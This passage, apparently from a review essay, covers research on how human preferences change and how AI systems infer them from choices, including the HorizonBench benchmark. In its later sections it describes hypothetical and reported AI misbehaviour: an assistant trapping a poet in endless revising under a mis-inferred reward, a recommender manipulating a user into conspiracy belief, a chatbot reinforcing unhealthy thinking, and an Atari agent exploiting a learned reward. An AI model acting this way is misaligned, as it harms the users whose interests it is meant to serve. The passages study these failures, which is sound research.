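| 4 | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| 7 | −0.09 | −1.97 |

If the life never suited him, the disappointment should be worst at the beginning. If he changed after he arrived, it should start small and grow. A diary would help distinguish the two, because he might later wrongly remember having been unhappy all along.

The teacher's diary wouldn't be conclusive. A bad first month could mean that he had lost his taste for solitude at forty-five or that he had never had it. If his disappointment grew slowly, the island might have changed rather than the teacher, perhaps because the ferry stopped running in October. The ferry would be the more likely explanation if neighbours with similar tastes also became unhappy that autumn.

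A disappointment that is there from the start can also have two causes. One critic of Wentworth and Lorell argued that when something turns out worse than expected, we have learned about the thing and not about our values. This would be true of the teacher if he hadn't known how much it rains on the island. But if he had accurately described an ordinary February day there before he left, including the rain, and predicted that he would love it, his mistake would have been about himself.

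Wentworth and Lorell's view also predicts that if a doctor told the teacher an underactive thyroid had been making him miserable all winter, he should stop treating that winter as evidence against life on the island and want that life again, at least on reflection. If he relied only on cached values, the diagnosis wouldn't change his preference, and he would need some good months there before he wanted to stay.

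The most direct test would have been to spend a winter there at thirty-five. If he had hated it then, it would seem that he could have discovered his dislike before fifty, and if he had loved it, that his preference had changed. But he might have hated it at thirty-five for a passing reason, such as a recent divorce, or loved it only because it was new. The winter might also have changed what he wanted afterwards, so it couldn't show exactly how he would have felt at fifty without that earlier winter.

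## How much do preferences change over a lifetime, and do people foresee it?

The teacher wanted the same life for fifteen years, then tired of it within a year. To find out how long wants usually last, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly over many years. They have done this mostly for personal values, which are broad aims such as security, pleasure or helping others that people rate by how much each one guides their lives. "Values" in this sense doesn't mean the learned value discussed in earlier sections. Herd thinks the two may be almost the same thing, but a questionnaire records only what people say matters to them.

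### The same people twelve years later

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used seven surveys of 1,599 Dutch people between 2008 and 2020. Participants were aged 16 to 84 at the start, and they rated phrases such as "an exciting life" and "family security". The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from each of their ratings, so a score shows how much a value matters to someone compared with their other values.

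Rank-order stability measures whether the people who care most about security at the start are still the ones who care most at the end. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept their place, and 0 means the starting order doesn't help predict the final one. Over the twelve years, the correlation averaged 0.44 across the nine values. It was highest for baby boomers, at 0.47, and lowest for Millennials, at 0.34, but the sample included only 106 Millennials.

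The average correlation of 0.44 over twelve years probably overstates how much people's values changed, because even their answers in 2008 and 2009 correlated at only 0.53. Few people overhaul their values in a year, so much of the difference between those answers probably comes from haste and passing moods. If nobody's values changed in that first year, the twelve-year correlation without this noise would be about 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83. Some people's values presumably did change, so the true figure is probably lower.

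Measured stability also depends on the questionnaire. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave a different one to 270 people who were in their twenties at the start. Their answers correlated at 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, which is more stable than the Dutch answers were over one year. Other people's descriptions of someone's values are about as stable over three years as that person's own, according to *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, so the stability isn't only in how people like to describe themselves.

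Rank-order stability can be perfect even if everyone changes by the same amount, so researchers also look at average change. The table gives two examples, in points on a seven-point scale, calculated from the Dutch study's growth curves for women without higher education.

| Generation | Average age in 2008 | Change in "an exciting life" over 12 years | Change in security over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
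| Millennials | 21 | −0.55 | +0.36 |
| Generation X | 37 | −0.30 | +0.17 |
| Baby boomers | 54 | −0.17 | +0.18 |
| Silent generation | 68 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The youngest changed most, but only by about half a point. The importance of pleasure, achievement and conformity didn't change reliably in any generation. These figures may understate change in the population, because the study included only the 24% of 2008 respondents who answered all seven surveys. People who stick with a survey for twelve years may be steadier in other ways too.

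Two longer German studies also found more change in early adulthood. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed a group of peace activists for 18 years and a sample of the general population for 26. All the values they measured changed up to the age of 40. As people aged, they cared more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. But the population survey measured the value of order and tradition by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership, so a rise at 32 may only reflect that many people of that age have just had a baby.

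### Age or generation?

In 2008, Dutch Millennials cared more about pleasure than people over 62 did. Pleasure may lose its appeal as people age, or people who grew up during the Second World War and just after it may never have valued it as much. Leijen and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the importance of pleasure hardly changed in any generation over the twelve years studied. They attribute most other differences between young and old to generation too.

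In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) analysed the same panel and attributed most of these differences to age. They included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, many of whom had answered only a few times, and left out the pandemic year of 2020. They agreed that generation mattered for how much people valued pleasure.

Two teams can disagree about the same panel because a person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth. Suppose the importance of security is

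A × age + B × year of birth + C × survey year

where A is the effect of ageing, B the effect of generation and C the effect of the times. Since age plus year of birth minus survey year is always zero, we can add 0.01 to A and B and subtract 0.01 from C, and every prediction stays the same. No amount of data can show which set of numbers is right. Researchers have to assume something, for example that the times had no steady effect of their own.

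Following the same people helps separate age from generation, because a person's year of birth doesn't change. If a woman cares more about security at 50 than at 38, her generation alone can't be the reason. But she may have changed because she got older or because of what happened in those years. The Dutch surveys began during a financial crisis, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu allowed for unemployment and economic growth but not for terrorist attacks or wars. The faster change among the young is better evidence of an effect of age, because events that affected everyone equally would not have caused it, though events could have affected the young more.

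The direction of change is less certain than its timing. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, older people in that study valued security and conformity more than younger people did, yet the same people came to value them slightly less over the three years. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz’s Value Orientations*, which covers 25 samples of adults, found that changes were small and rarely matched what theory or comparisons between age groups would suggest.

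### When the surroundings change

Most people's surroundings change slowly, but a migrant's change within days. Rudnev (2013) explains that this makes migrants a good test of whether values respond to surroundings. If they do, migrants' values should move towards those of the new country. If values instead form in youth and then stay fixed, migrants should keep those of the country they grew up in.

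Someone who moves to a country may already share its values, so comparing migrants with the people they left behind can't show whether the migrants' values changed. In *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues instead followed people through changes they had chosen, such as migration. Values shifted to fit the new setting most clearly among the migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways. They may have learned from what brought rewards in the new country, or adopted aims they saw their neighbours pursue, as Rigoli proposes.

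Migration also changes what people expect. Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo (2013), in *Group-Level and Intraindividual Stability of National Stereotypes*, studied people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland. After they arrived, they thought the typical Finn was less kind than they had thought before, which doesn't imply that they valued kindness any less. Such studies also lose many participants. Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues (2015), in *The mixed blessings of migration*, began with 225 migrants and ended with 85. If the unhappiest migrants went home or stopped answering, those who remained would make the group seem to have adapted better than it did.

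A temporary change of surroundings may change preferences only temporarily. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* describes astronauts who came to care more about power and pleasure and less about helping the people close to them. These changes later reversed. Anyone who questioned the astronauts only in the middle of their missions might have mistaken the changes for lasting ones.

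### Does learning explain the pattern?

A reward learner should change most when much of its experience is new, so learning could explain why people's values change faster at 21 than at 54. Under the temporal-difference rule, each experience changes an estimate by the learning rate times the prediction error, so the slowdown could come from a drop in either one. Suppose a young woman has a learning rate of 0.5 and an experience produces an error of 1, which changes her estimate of a reward by 0.5. Thirty years later, a typical experience changes it by only 0.1. Her learning rate may have dropped to 0.1 while the typical error is still 1, or her learning rate may still be 0.5 while her life has become so repetitive that the typical error is only 0.2. People can make their lives more repetitive by avoiding whatever once went badly, as in the hot-stove effect.

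To separate the two explanations, we would have to compare young and old people who face the same surprises, such as migrants aged 25 and 60 who arrive in the same town. If the learning rate falls with age, the older migrants' preferences should change less in response to the same experiences. If their preferences had been stable only because nothing new happened to them at home, they should change as much as the younger migrants' preferences. The researcher would need to record what each migrant encountered, because a 60-year-old who spends her days with relatives from home may meet few surprises.

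*The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009) suggests that a repetitive environment, more than age itself, keeps values stable. People's values changed more if they had been through more life-changing events, and age made only a marginal difference once the researchers took those events into account. But changes in values may also cause the events. Someone who has stopped caring about status may resign from a bank, and the data would then include both the resignation and the change in values that led to it.

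A learning rate can also fall because of experience rather than age. A learner who gives every experience equal weight moves her estimate by a tenth of the error at her tenth dinner party and by a hundredth at her hundredth. At 60, she will hardly change her mind about dinner parties, but if she takes up sailing, she should learn how much she likes it as fast as a 20-year-old would. Comparing how fast old people's preferences change for familiar and new activities would test this.

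In laboratory tasks, learning doesn't simply decline from youth to old age. Nussenbaum and Hartley (2019) reviewed a decade of studies and found no consistent difference in learning rates between children, adolescents and adults. More consistently, people chose less randomly as they grew up. Eckstein and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 a game in which the rewarded option switched without warning, and those aged 13 to 15 did best. In older adults, Chowdhury and colleagues (2013) found an incomplete prediction-error signal in the nucleus accumbens. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, raised some of these people's learning rates to the level of young adults. That supports a decline in old age, but these tasks last minutes, and someone who is slow to learn which picture is rewarded may still change her values over ten years.

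Learning rates also can't explain why people come to want security more and excitement less. One possible reason is biological maturation. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers. If this sensitivity fades as the brain matures, excitement itself may become less rewarding, without people correcting any forecast of it. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* describes a matching pattern, in which people become more focused on themselves and on new experiences in adolescence, and less so in adulthood.

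Another explanation is that people take on new roles. Leijen and colleagues suggest that parenthood may have changed the Millennials' values, though they didn't test this. If parenthood is responsible, the change should follow the birth of a first child, whether the parent is 22 or 42. Maturation should instead change people of the same age in similar ways, whether or not they have children. The parenthood explanation is compatible with learning, because people learn a great deal from having a baby.

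The psychologist Laura Carstensen proposes a third explanation, that people's goals depend on how much time they think they have left. In experiments in the 1990s, she and her colleagues asked people to imagine a free half hour and choose whom to spend it with. Older people mostly chose a close relative over a new acquaintance or the author of a book they had read. Younger people did the same when they imagined they would soon move far away. Older people's preference for the relative disappeared when they imagined a medical advance that would give them twenty more years.

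Cached values can't explain these switches, because nobody had received a new reward. Model-based evaluation can, because someone with twenty years to enjoy a friendship can expect more from a new acquaintance. But choosing an imaginary companion is very different from changing one's values, and the Dutch data fit the theory only partly. If a shorter future makes people concentrate on those close to them, older adults should come to care more about being loving and helpful. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that younger adults came to care more about this, while older adults came to care slightly less.

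### The end-of-history illusion

Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested whether people foresee such changes in *The End of History Illusion* (2013). Across several studies, they questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some rated their current values and the values they expected to hold in ten years. Others rated their current values and the values they remembered holding ten years before. The researchers compared, for example, the change 30-year-olds predicted with the change 40-year-olds remembered, since both concern the decade from 30 to 40. People of all ages remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. The same was true of personality and of favourites such as food and music.

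They also asked one group what they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and another group what they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform that week. The average answers were $129 and $80. If tastes change as much in the next decade as in the last, the first group was offering too much.

The comparison depends on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because they like to think they have improved. For personality, Quoidbach and his colleagues checked this against an American study that had measured the same people about ten years apart. Remembered change was close to the measured change, and predicted change was smaller. They had no such check for values or favourite bands.

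A more serious problem is that a prediction of no change can be the best one available. Suppose half of all 30-year-olds will care 1 point more about security at 40 and the other half will care 1 point less, but none can tell which group they are in. Each should predict no change, because that is the average of the possibilities. Ten years later, everyone correctly remembers a change of 1 point. The study would then find an illusion although nobody had reasoned badly. Asking people how much they expect to change *in either direction* would avoid this. The objection applies less to the concert prices, because someone who knows her taste will change, even if she can't say how, has reason to offer less for her present favourite.

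Haas and Omura (2022) found that the gap between remembered and predicted change in personality and life satisfaction was larger among Americans than among Japanese people. The Americans also viewed their past more negatively. Some of the gap may therefore come from how people remember themselves rather than from a failure to foresee change.

People also underestimate how much personality changes in general. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. They thought personality changed less than almost anything else on the list. Data on 166,971 people from four countries showed that it changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) found an average rank-order stability of only 0.31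 for personality traits over fifty years, after correcting for measurement error. A person who predicts that her own personality will stay the same may be applying a common belief about everyone. Wright and colleagues didn't find the same misconception about the other characteristics, so it may not extend to values or tastes.

### Projection bias

George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) describe a different mistake, in which people know that their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They call it projection bias. In its simplest form,

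predicted utility = (1 − b) × future utility + b × present utility

- Utility is how much a person values something, given their tastes at the time.
- b, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. At 0 the prediction is correct, and at 1 the person expects to feel exactly as they do now.

Suppose a 25-year-old man values a weekend at a music festival at 9 and will value it at 3 when he is 45. If b is 0.5, he predicts that he will value it at (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 9) = 6. He correctly expects to enjoy festivals less, but he predicts only half of the drop. If he were offered a ticket now for a festival in twenty years, at a price equivalent to 5, he would buy it and later regret it.

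Much of the evidence concerns changes over hours or weeks. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing and found that customers were more likely to return items they had ordered on colder days. They had apparently bought for the weather on the day they ordered. The full rats that kept pressing for food made a similar mistake, but they had eaten that food only when hungry, so they had never had the chance to learn how it tasted when they were full, whereas the shoppers had experienced warmer weather many times.

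It is less clear that b stays the same over twenty years. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, collected data that could test the idea over a few months. To find out how often an AI assistant should expect its users' preferences to change, they asked 160 people to rate 52 everyday preferences, such as those for spicy food and crowded places, seven times over 13 weeks. In every survey but the last, people also predicted their later ratings. If they show projection bias, they should predict smaller changes in their ratings than actually occur. But ratings also vary by chance, which nobody can predict, so a fair test would look only at steady changes.

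The same people named a new experience they were planning and six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, 470 of these experiences had gone ahead and had complete ratings. In 17.5% of those cases, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes might have happened anyway. A comparison with cancelled plans, which Li and colleagues left out of this calculation, would help show whether the experiences were the cause. Most participants were also under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training, so the figure may not apply to other people.

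### Parenthood

The projection formula assumes that a person has some idea of how they will feel. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices they have none. People can't know what durian, a strong-smelling fruit, tastes like until they try it. Paul thinks having a child is like this, but that it can also change what a person cares about most. A woman who tries to decide by imagining life as a parent can't imagine it well enough to put a value on it, and having the child may replace the preferences she is using to judge it. Paul concludes that she can't choose rationally in the usual way, by comparing how good each life would be for her.

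A woman deciding whether to have a child can ask parents how their lives are going, and so estimate how good parenthood is likely to be for her without knowing what it feels like. Suppose that among a hundred parents who were much like her before they had children, 80 rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and 20 rate them at 2. Her best estimate of her own rating as a parent is (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 2) = 6.8, which she can compare with the ratings of similar people who stayed childless.

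Other people's reports can be surprisingly useful. In an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues (2009), women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Those who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him predicted better than those who had seen his photograph and read his profile. But a short date changes people little, and the other woman had made no irreversible choice that she might want to defend. Parents, by contrast, may rate parenthood highly partly because people tend to like what they have chosen. Surveys that start before people have children would help, because researchers could compare the same people's lives with and without children.

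Even accurate reports from parents may not settle whether to have a child. A woman might believe them and expect to be happy as a mother, yet still not want a child, just as Byrnes believes cocaine would feel good but doesn't want it. If she values solitude and travel now but would value them much less after the birth, the parents' ratings indicate how satisfied she would be by her later standards. Paul suggests that she should instead ask whether she wants to find out what that life is like and who she would become. She can go by the ratings if she thinks only future satisfaction matters. But if she thinks her present preferences count too, she needs a reason to give them up, and other parents' satisfaction may not provide one.

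## Can an observer predict someone's future preferences from their present choices?

A woman deciding whether to have a child can at least ask parents who were once like her. An observer often has much less information, perhaps only a record of one person's past choices.

Suppose Nina and Tom both run every morning. Nina dislikes running and does it only for her health. Tom loves running and never thinks about his health. The run itself is worth −2 to Nina and 3 to Tom, and the health it brings is worth 5 to Nina and nothing to Tom. Then a pill comes out that gives the same health benefit as a daily run. The table shows what each option is worth to them per day.

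| | Run, no pill | Stay in, no pill | Run, with the pill | Stay in, with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Tom | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Before the pill, running is worth 3 more than staying in to both of them. If their choices are slightly random and depend only on that difference, they will run equally often, and an observer with ten years of records won't be able to tell them apart. Once the pill is available, Nina is better off staying in, while Tom has no reason to stop running.

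To predict this, an observer would need to know several things that the daily runs don't reveal:

- Primary rewards. Tom may love the exertion itself, or the company of the people he meets in the park. If it is the company, he will stop when they move away.
- Acquired rewards. After ten years, Nina may have come to value running for its own sake, and then she might keep running even with the pill.
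- Beliefs. Nina will give up running only if she believes that the pill works.
- The learning rule. If Nina works out what each option leads to, she can stop on the first day. If she relies on cached values, she may take the pill and carry on running until something, such as a sprained ankle, keeps her at home for a few days.
- Likely experiences. Nina's doctor may never mention the pill, and she may never sprain her ankle.

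### What the standard method learns

Researchers who train AI systems have a similar problem when they try to learn what people want from what they choose. In a common method, a person watches two short clips of behaviour, such as a program playing a game, and picks the one she prefers. A computer then looks for a reward for each situation that would explain her choices. It usually assumes that

probability of choosing clip 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

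where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards within the two clips. If clip 1 is better by 3, people should choose it about 95% of the time.

The formula leaves out what happens after a clip ends. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and every step has a reward of −1. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people will be split evenly, but almost anyone would prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer.

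*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much worse it is than the best the robot could have done. Walking towards the goal has a regret of 0. If the robot takes two steps away, it is then seven steps from the goal, so the whole trip will take nine steps instead of five, a regret of 4. An earlier study by Knox and others found that regret explained people's choices better than the reward within the clips did.

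If people choose by regret but the computer assumes they choose by reward, it learns each action's *advantage*, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action always scores 0 and the others score less. Knox and colleagues prove that this mistake is harmless if the computer learns the advantages exactly. No plan can total more than 0, and a plan reaches 0 only by taking the best action every time. A computer that treats advantages as rewards will therefore still choose the best actions, and it may learn them faster because each action's score immediately reflects whether it was a good choice.

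That explains why the standard method can work well even if its assumption about people is wrong. But the method can still fail to predict what someone will do when their circumstances change. Before the pill, the advantage of running for Nina is 0 and that of staying in is −3. A program that treats these numbers as her rewards correctly predicts that she will run. But the numbers depend on there being no pill. Once there is one, the advantage of running should be −2 and that of staying in should be 0, and a program that still uses the old numbers will predict that she keeps running.

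Small errors in the advantages can also matter. Adding the same amount to every action's advantage doesn't change the comparison between two clips of equal length, so an observer can't work out that amount from people's choices. But if it makes walking in a circle rewarding, a program can collect reward forever without finishing its task. If every circle has a negative total, the program will try to finish as soon as possible, even when it should keep going.

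In 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned advantages as rewards with using them directly. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction the researchers had predicted. A computer generated all the preferences according to the regret formula, so the simulations show what would follow if people chose that way, but they don't test whether people do.

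### The poet and her assistant

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a similar mistake can be much more harmful. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she chose the vegetables for her health and would rather have had the ice cream. An assistant that sees only her choice may assign a high reward to vegetables in either case.

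They say that an inferred reward *conflates* reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

inferred reward = (1 − d) × true reward + d × value

- d is the degree of conflation, which is more than 0 and at most 1.
- Marklund and colleagues measure value relative to the person's long-run average reward, and don't discount later rewards.

Multiplying every inferred reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't affect the definition, because neither changes which policy is best.

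The main example has three states, which we can illustrate with a poet. On most days she is waiting for an idea, which is worth 0, and each day she has a 1% chance of getting one. She then has to spend a day revising, which she hates and which is worth −1. The next day she has a finished poem, worth 20, and after that she goes back to waiting. She could also keep revising the same poem forever.

If she finishes each poem as soon as she can, an average cycle has 100 days of waiting, one of revising and one with a finished poem. Her total reward is 19 over 102 days, or about 0.19 a day. If she revises forever, she gets −1 a day, the worst possible result.

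Suppose her assistant gets everything right except the reward for a day of revising, which it estimates at 1. By that estimate, endless revising earns 1 a day and her usual routine only 21/102, or about 0.21. An assistant that maximises her inferred reward will therefore keep her revising, and she will actually get −1 a day. A smaller error would have the same effect, since the condition in the longer version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), implies that any inferred reward for revising above about 0.198 is enough.

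The assistant could easily make this mistake because a poet who is revising is only a day away from a finished poem. The table shows how conflation changes the numbers when the value of waiting is set to 0.

| | Waiting | Revising | Finished poem | Daily average if she finishes | Daily average if she revises for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
| Inferred reward, d = 0.05 | 0 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
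| Inferred reward, d = 0.1 | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Inferred reward, d = 1 (value only) | 0 | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | 18.63 |

The assistant still wants her to finish her poems when d is 0.05, but it wants her to revise them forever once d is above about 0.06. If a finished poem were worth 100 instead of 20, a d of about 0.02 would be enough to make the assistant want her to revise forever.

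Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems, which in the poet's terms are:

1. However small the degree of conflation, the assistant will keep her revising if a finished poem is worth enough and ideas are rare enough. For a d of 0.1, the proof guarantees this when a poem is worth more than 900 and the daily chance of an idea is below about 3%. As the table shows, it can happen well short of that.
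2. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point, and judge each step by its reward plus the value of where it leads. If the computer assumes that only reward matters, then with unlimited data it will infer a reward that is simply the value, apart from a constant. The starting point is the same for both steps and cancels out, so the only difference left is in the value of where they lead. The comparisons also have to link all the states.
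3. A reward inferred in this way always leads the assistant to keep the poet revising, as long as a finished poem is worth slightly more than 1. With a 1% chance of an idea, the exact figure is about 1.01.

This error would be hard to notice, because the inferred reward predicts each of the poet's one-step choices correctly. After a day of revising, she would rather finish the poem than revise again, and the bottom row of the table correctly gives finishing the higher value (19.81 versus 18.63). The error causes problems when a program adds up these numbers over many days, because finishing a poem means another long wait.

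Mistaking advantage for reward would not cause this problem. Another day of revising is worth about 1.19 less to the poet than finishing, so revising has an advantage of −1.19 and finishing has an advantage of 0. The assistant would give her no credit for merely being close to a finished poem.

### How common is this failure?

The result depends on two features of the poet's life. Finishing a poem is very rewarding, but she can't do it often. Revising leads to finished poems and she can do it as often as she likes, though a day of revising is worse than her average day. Nina's life is different because a run brings its health benefit every day. An assistant that thought Nina loved running might discourage her from taking the pill, which would leave her worse off by 2 a day, but it wouldn't trap her in the worst possible life.

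Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem covers only the three-state example, and that real inferred rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect the problem to be more general but haven't proved it. The example also assumes an assistant that maximises the inferred reward and never corrects it, though a real poet would presumably switch the assistant off.

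In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, a program learned to play Atari games from rewards inferred from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the program climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. A video of the game shows the inferred reward rising as the program climbed, as we would expect if people had approved of climbing because it led to the key.

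One remedy is to change the formula. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes a method that scores each clip by the reward within it plus the value of its final state, and learns both from people's choices. This can work only if the choices contain enough information. When two clips end in the same state, the value of that state cancels out, so the choice between them depends only on the reward along the way. The pill gives Nina a choice like this, since she ends up healthy whether she runs or stays in. An observer who has only seen her choose between running with the health benefit and staying in without it can't tell why she runs, even with a better formula.

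Van Roy also suggests that a system should ask when it is unsure. Someone could ask Nina whether she would still run if a pill gave her the same health benefits. Her answer would be useful, but she may not be able to tell whether she values running for itself or as a means to health.

### If the means has become an end

Marklund and colleagues treat the true reward as fixed, so a reward the assistant wrongly gives to revising stays wrong. But suppose that after twenty years the poet has come to love revising, and a day of it is now worth 1 to her whatever happens to the poem. The assistant that inferred a reward of 1 is now right, and it would be a mistake to hurry her along because she used to hate revising.

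If she liked revising less, so that it was worth only 0.1, she would still do better to finish her poems, which would bring her 20.1 in 102 days, or about 0.2 a day. Someone can enjoy part of their work without wanting to do only that part.

An observer could try to find out which poet she is by watching what she does with a poem that is ready to publish. If she sends it off at once, she probably doesn't value revising much for its own sake. If she keeps revising, she may love doing it, or she may think the poem isn't good enough yet, in which case revising is still a means to an end. It would help to see whether she continues after learning that nobody will ever publish the poem, though she might keep revising for a while out of habit.

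Even a correct inference can go out of date. An observer may rightly conclude that Nina hates running at 30 and predict that she will quit and take the pill as soon as it comes out. If it comes out when she is 45 and has learned to love her morning run, the prediction will be wrong. A model with a single, fixed reward function can't represent this change.

### When a forecast changes the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model in which a person's preferences can change. Besides the usual state of the world, the model includes the person's cognitive state, meaning her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges things. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. An AI system's actions can change the world, the person's cognitive state, or both, so she may later judge an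 event bad that she would judge good now.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so the first one is worth −100 to him. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth 100. Five in a row are worth −100 + 400 = 300, while being left alone is worth 0. A system that maximises Bob's total reward, scoring each moment by how he feels at the time, will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems do something similar when designers train them to maximise clicks over a long period, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

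Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him from being converted. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system first learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him forever. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking, and then encourages them.

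Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences a system should serve. All eight either allow influence that seems wrong or are so cautious that in many situations the system may do nothing. The numbers alone can't show which influence is acceptable. The children in Rozin's village also disliked chilli at first and later loved it, and few people would say their families had manipulated them. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

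These examples show what a system could gain by influencing people, not how much real systems do influence them. Still, they show that acting on a prediction about people's preferences can affect whether it comes true. Suppose a music service has 100 listeners who have never heard opera, and 30 of them would come to love it if they heard it a few times. The service predicts that none of them will love opera, so it never plays them any. Two years later none of them does, and the prediction looks 100% accurate. If the service had played opera to all of them a few times, the prediction would have been right for only 70.

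A music service could learn how hearing opera changes listeners' preferences by playing it to some listeners chosen at random, though it would bore most of them. The service would then need to forecast what each listener will want if she hears opera and what she will want if she doesn't. Even if both forecasts were good, they wouldn't show which preferences the service should help her develop.

An observer who only asks questions can also affect the answers. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people's preferences depended on how researchers measured them. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. If someone asks Nina every month whether she still enjoys running, her answers may partly reflect the questions.

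### Can AI models tell when a preference has changed?

An AI assistant that talks to someone for months has much more evidence about their preferences than a list of choices would provide. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to test whether AI models can use such conversations to work out what a person wants now. It has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has a six-month history of conversations with an assistant, which averages about the length of a 400-page book.

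In one example, a restaurant owner asks for comfort after a break-up and says she likes stories and imagery. Over the next few months, which include her restaurant burning down and her winning an award, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. Later she is nervous about a radio debate and asks the assistant to boost her confidence. The model must choose among five replies that would all suit the moment. The correct one is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong ones tells her a story, which she would have liked before.

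Li and colleagues tested 25 models on the full set. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. Ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Models could score below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five AI models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations, which removed questions where the obvious answer was correct.

When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the old one 29.2% of the time on average. Errors spread evenly over the four wrong answers would have given 25%, and all 25 models were above that. But the models did almost as badly on preferences that had never changed, averaging 27.9% correct compared with 25.1% for changed ones, so most of their difficulty had little to do with change.

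Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, answered a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences. The table shows how they scored when given different amounts of information.

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All six months of conversation | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

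Stating the user's new preference helped the models, which suggests that they had trouble working out what a life event meant for the user's preferences. Even then, GPT-6 Astra answered only about half the questions correctly. Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the text alone doesn't explain the models' errors.

Searching the conversations for relevant passages made the older models worse. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking the same number of passages at random would have found it for 22.1%. Someone who talks about a fire at her restaurant doesn't usually mention how she likes to be comforted, so a search for her preferences is likely to miss that conversation.

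People do better when they are shown the relevant event. Li and colleagues gave three people a user's old preference and what the user had said about the event, and asked them to choose the new preference from five options. The majority chose the intended answer for 52 of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they didn't have to find the event or match the preference to a reply.

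The benchmark is also a limited test of predicting real people. A language model invented both the events and the changes that followed, so a high score would show that a model can tell what a story implies about a character. Real people may react to a fire in ways no reader would guess. The questions also come after the event, but a forecaster would have to predict the fire too, or at least say what the owner would want if it happened.

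The ratings that Li and colleagues collected from 160 real people would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give a model someone's early ratings and planned experiences, then have it predict their ratings at the end of the 13 weeks. To be useful, its predictions would have to be more accurate than assuming no change. Researchers could also test whether they are more accurate than the person's own forecast.
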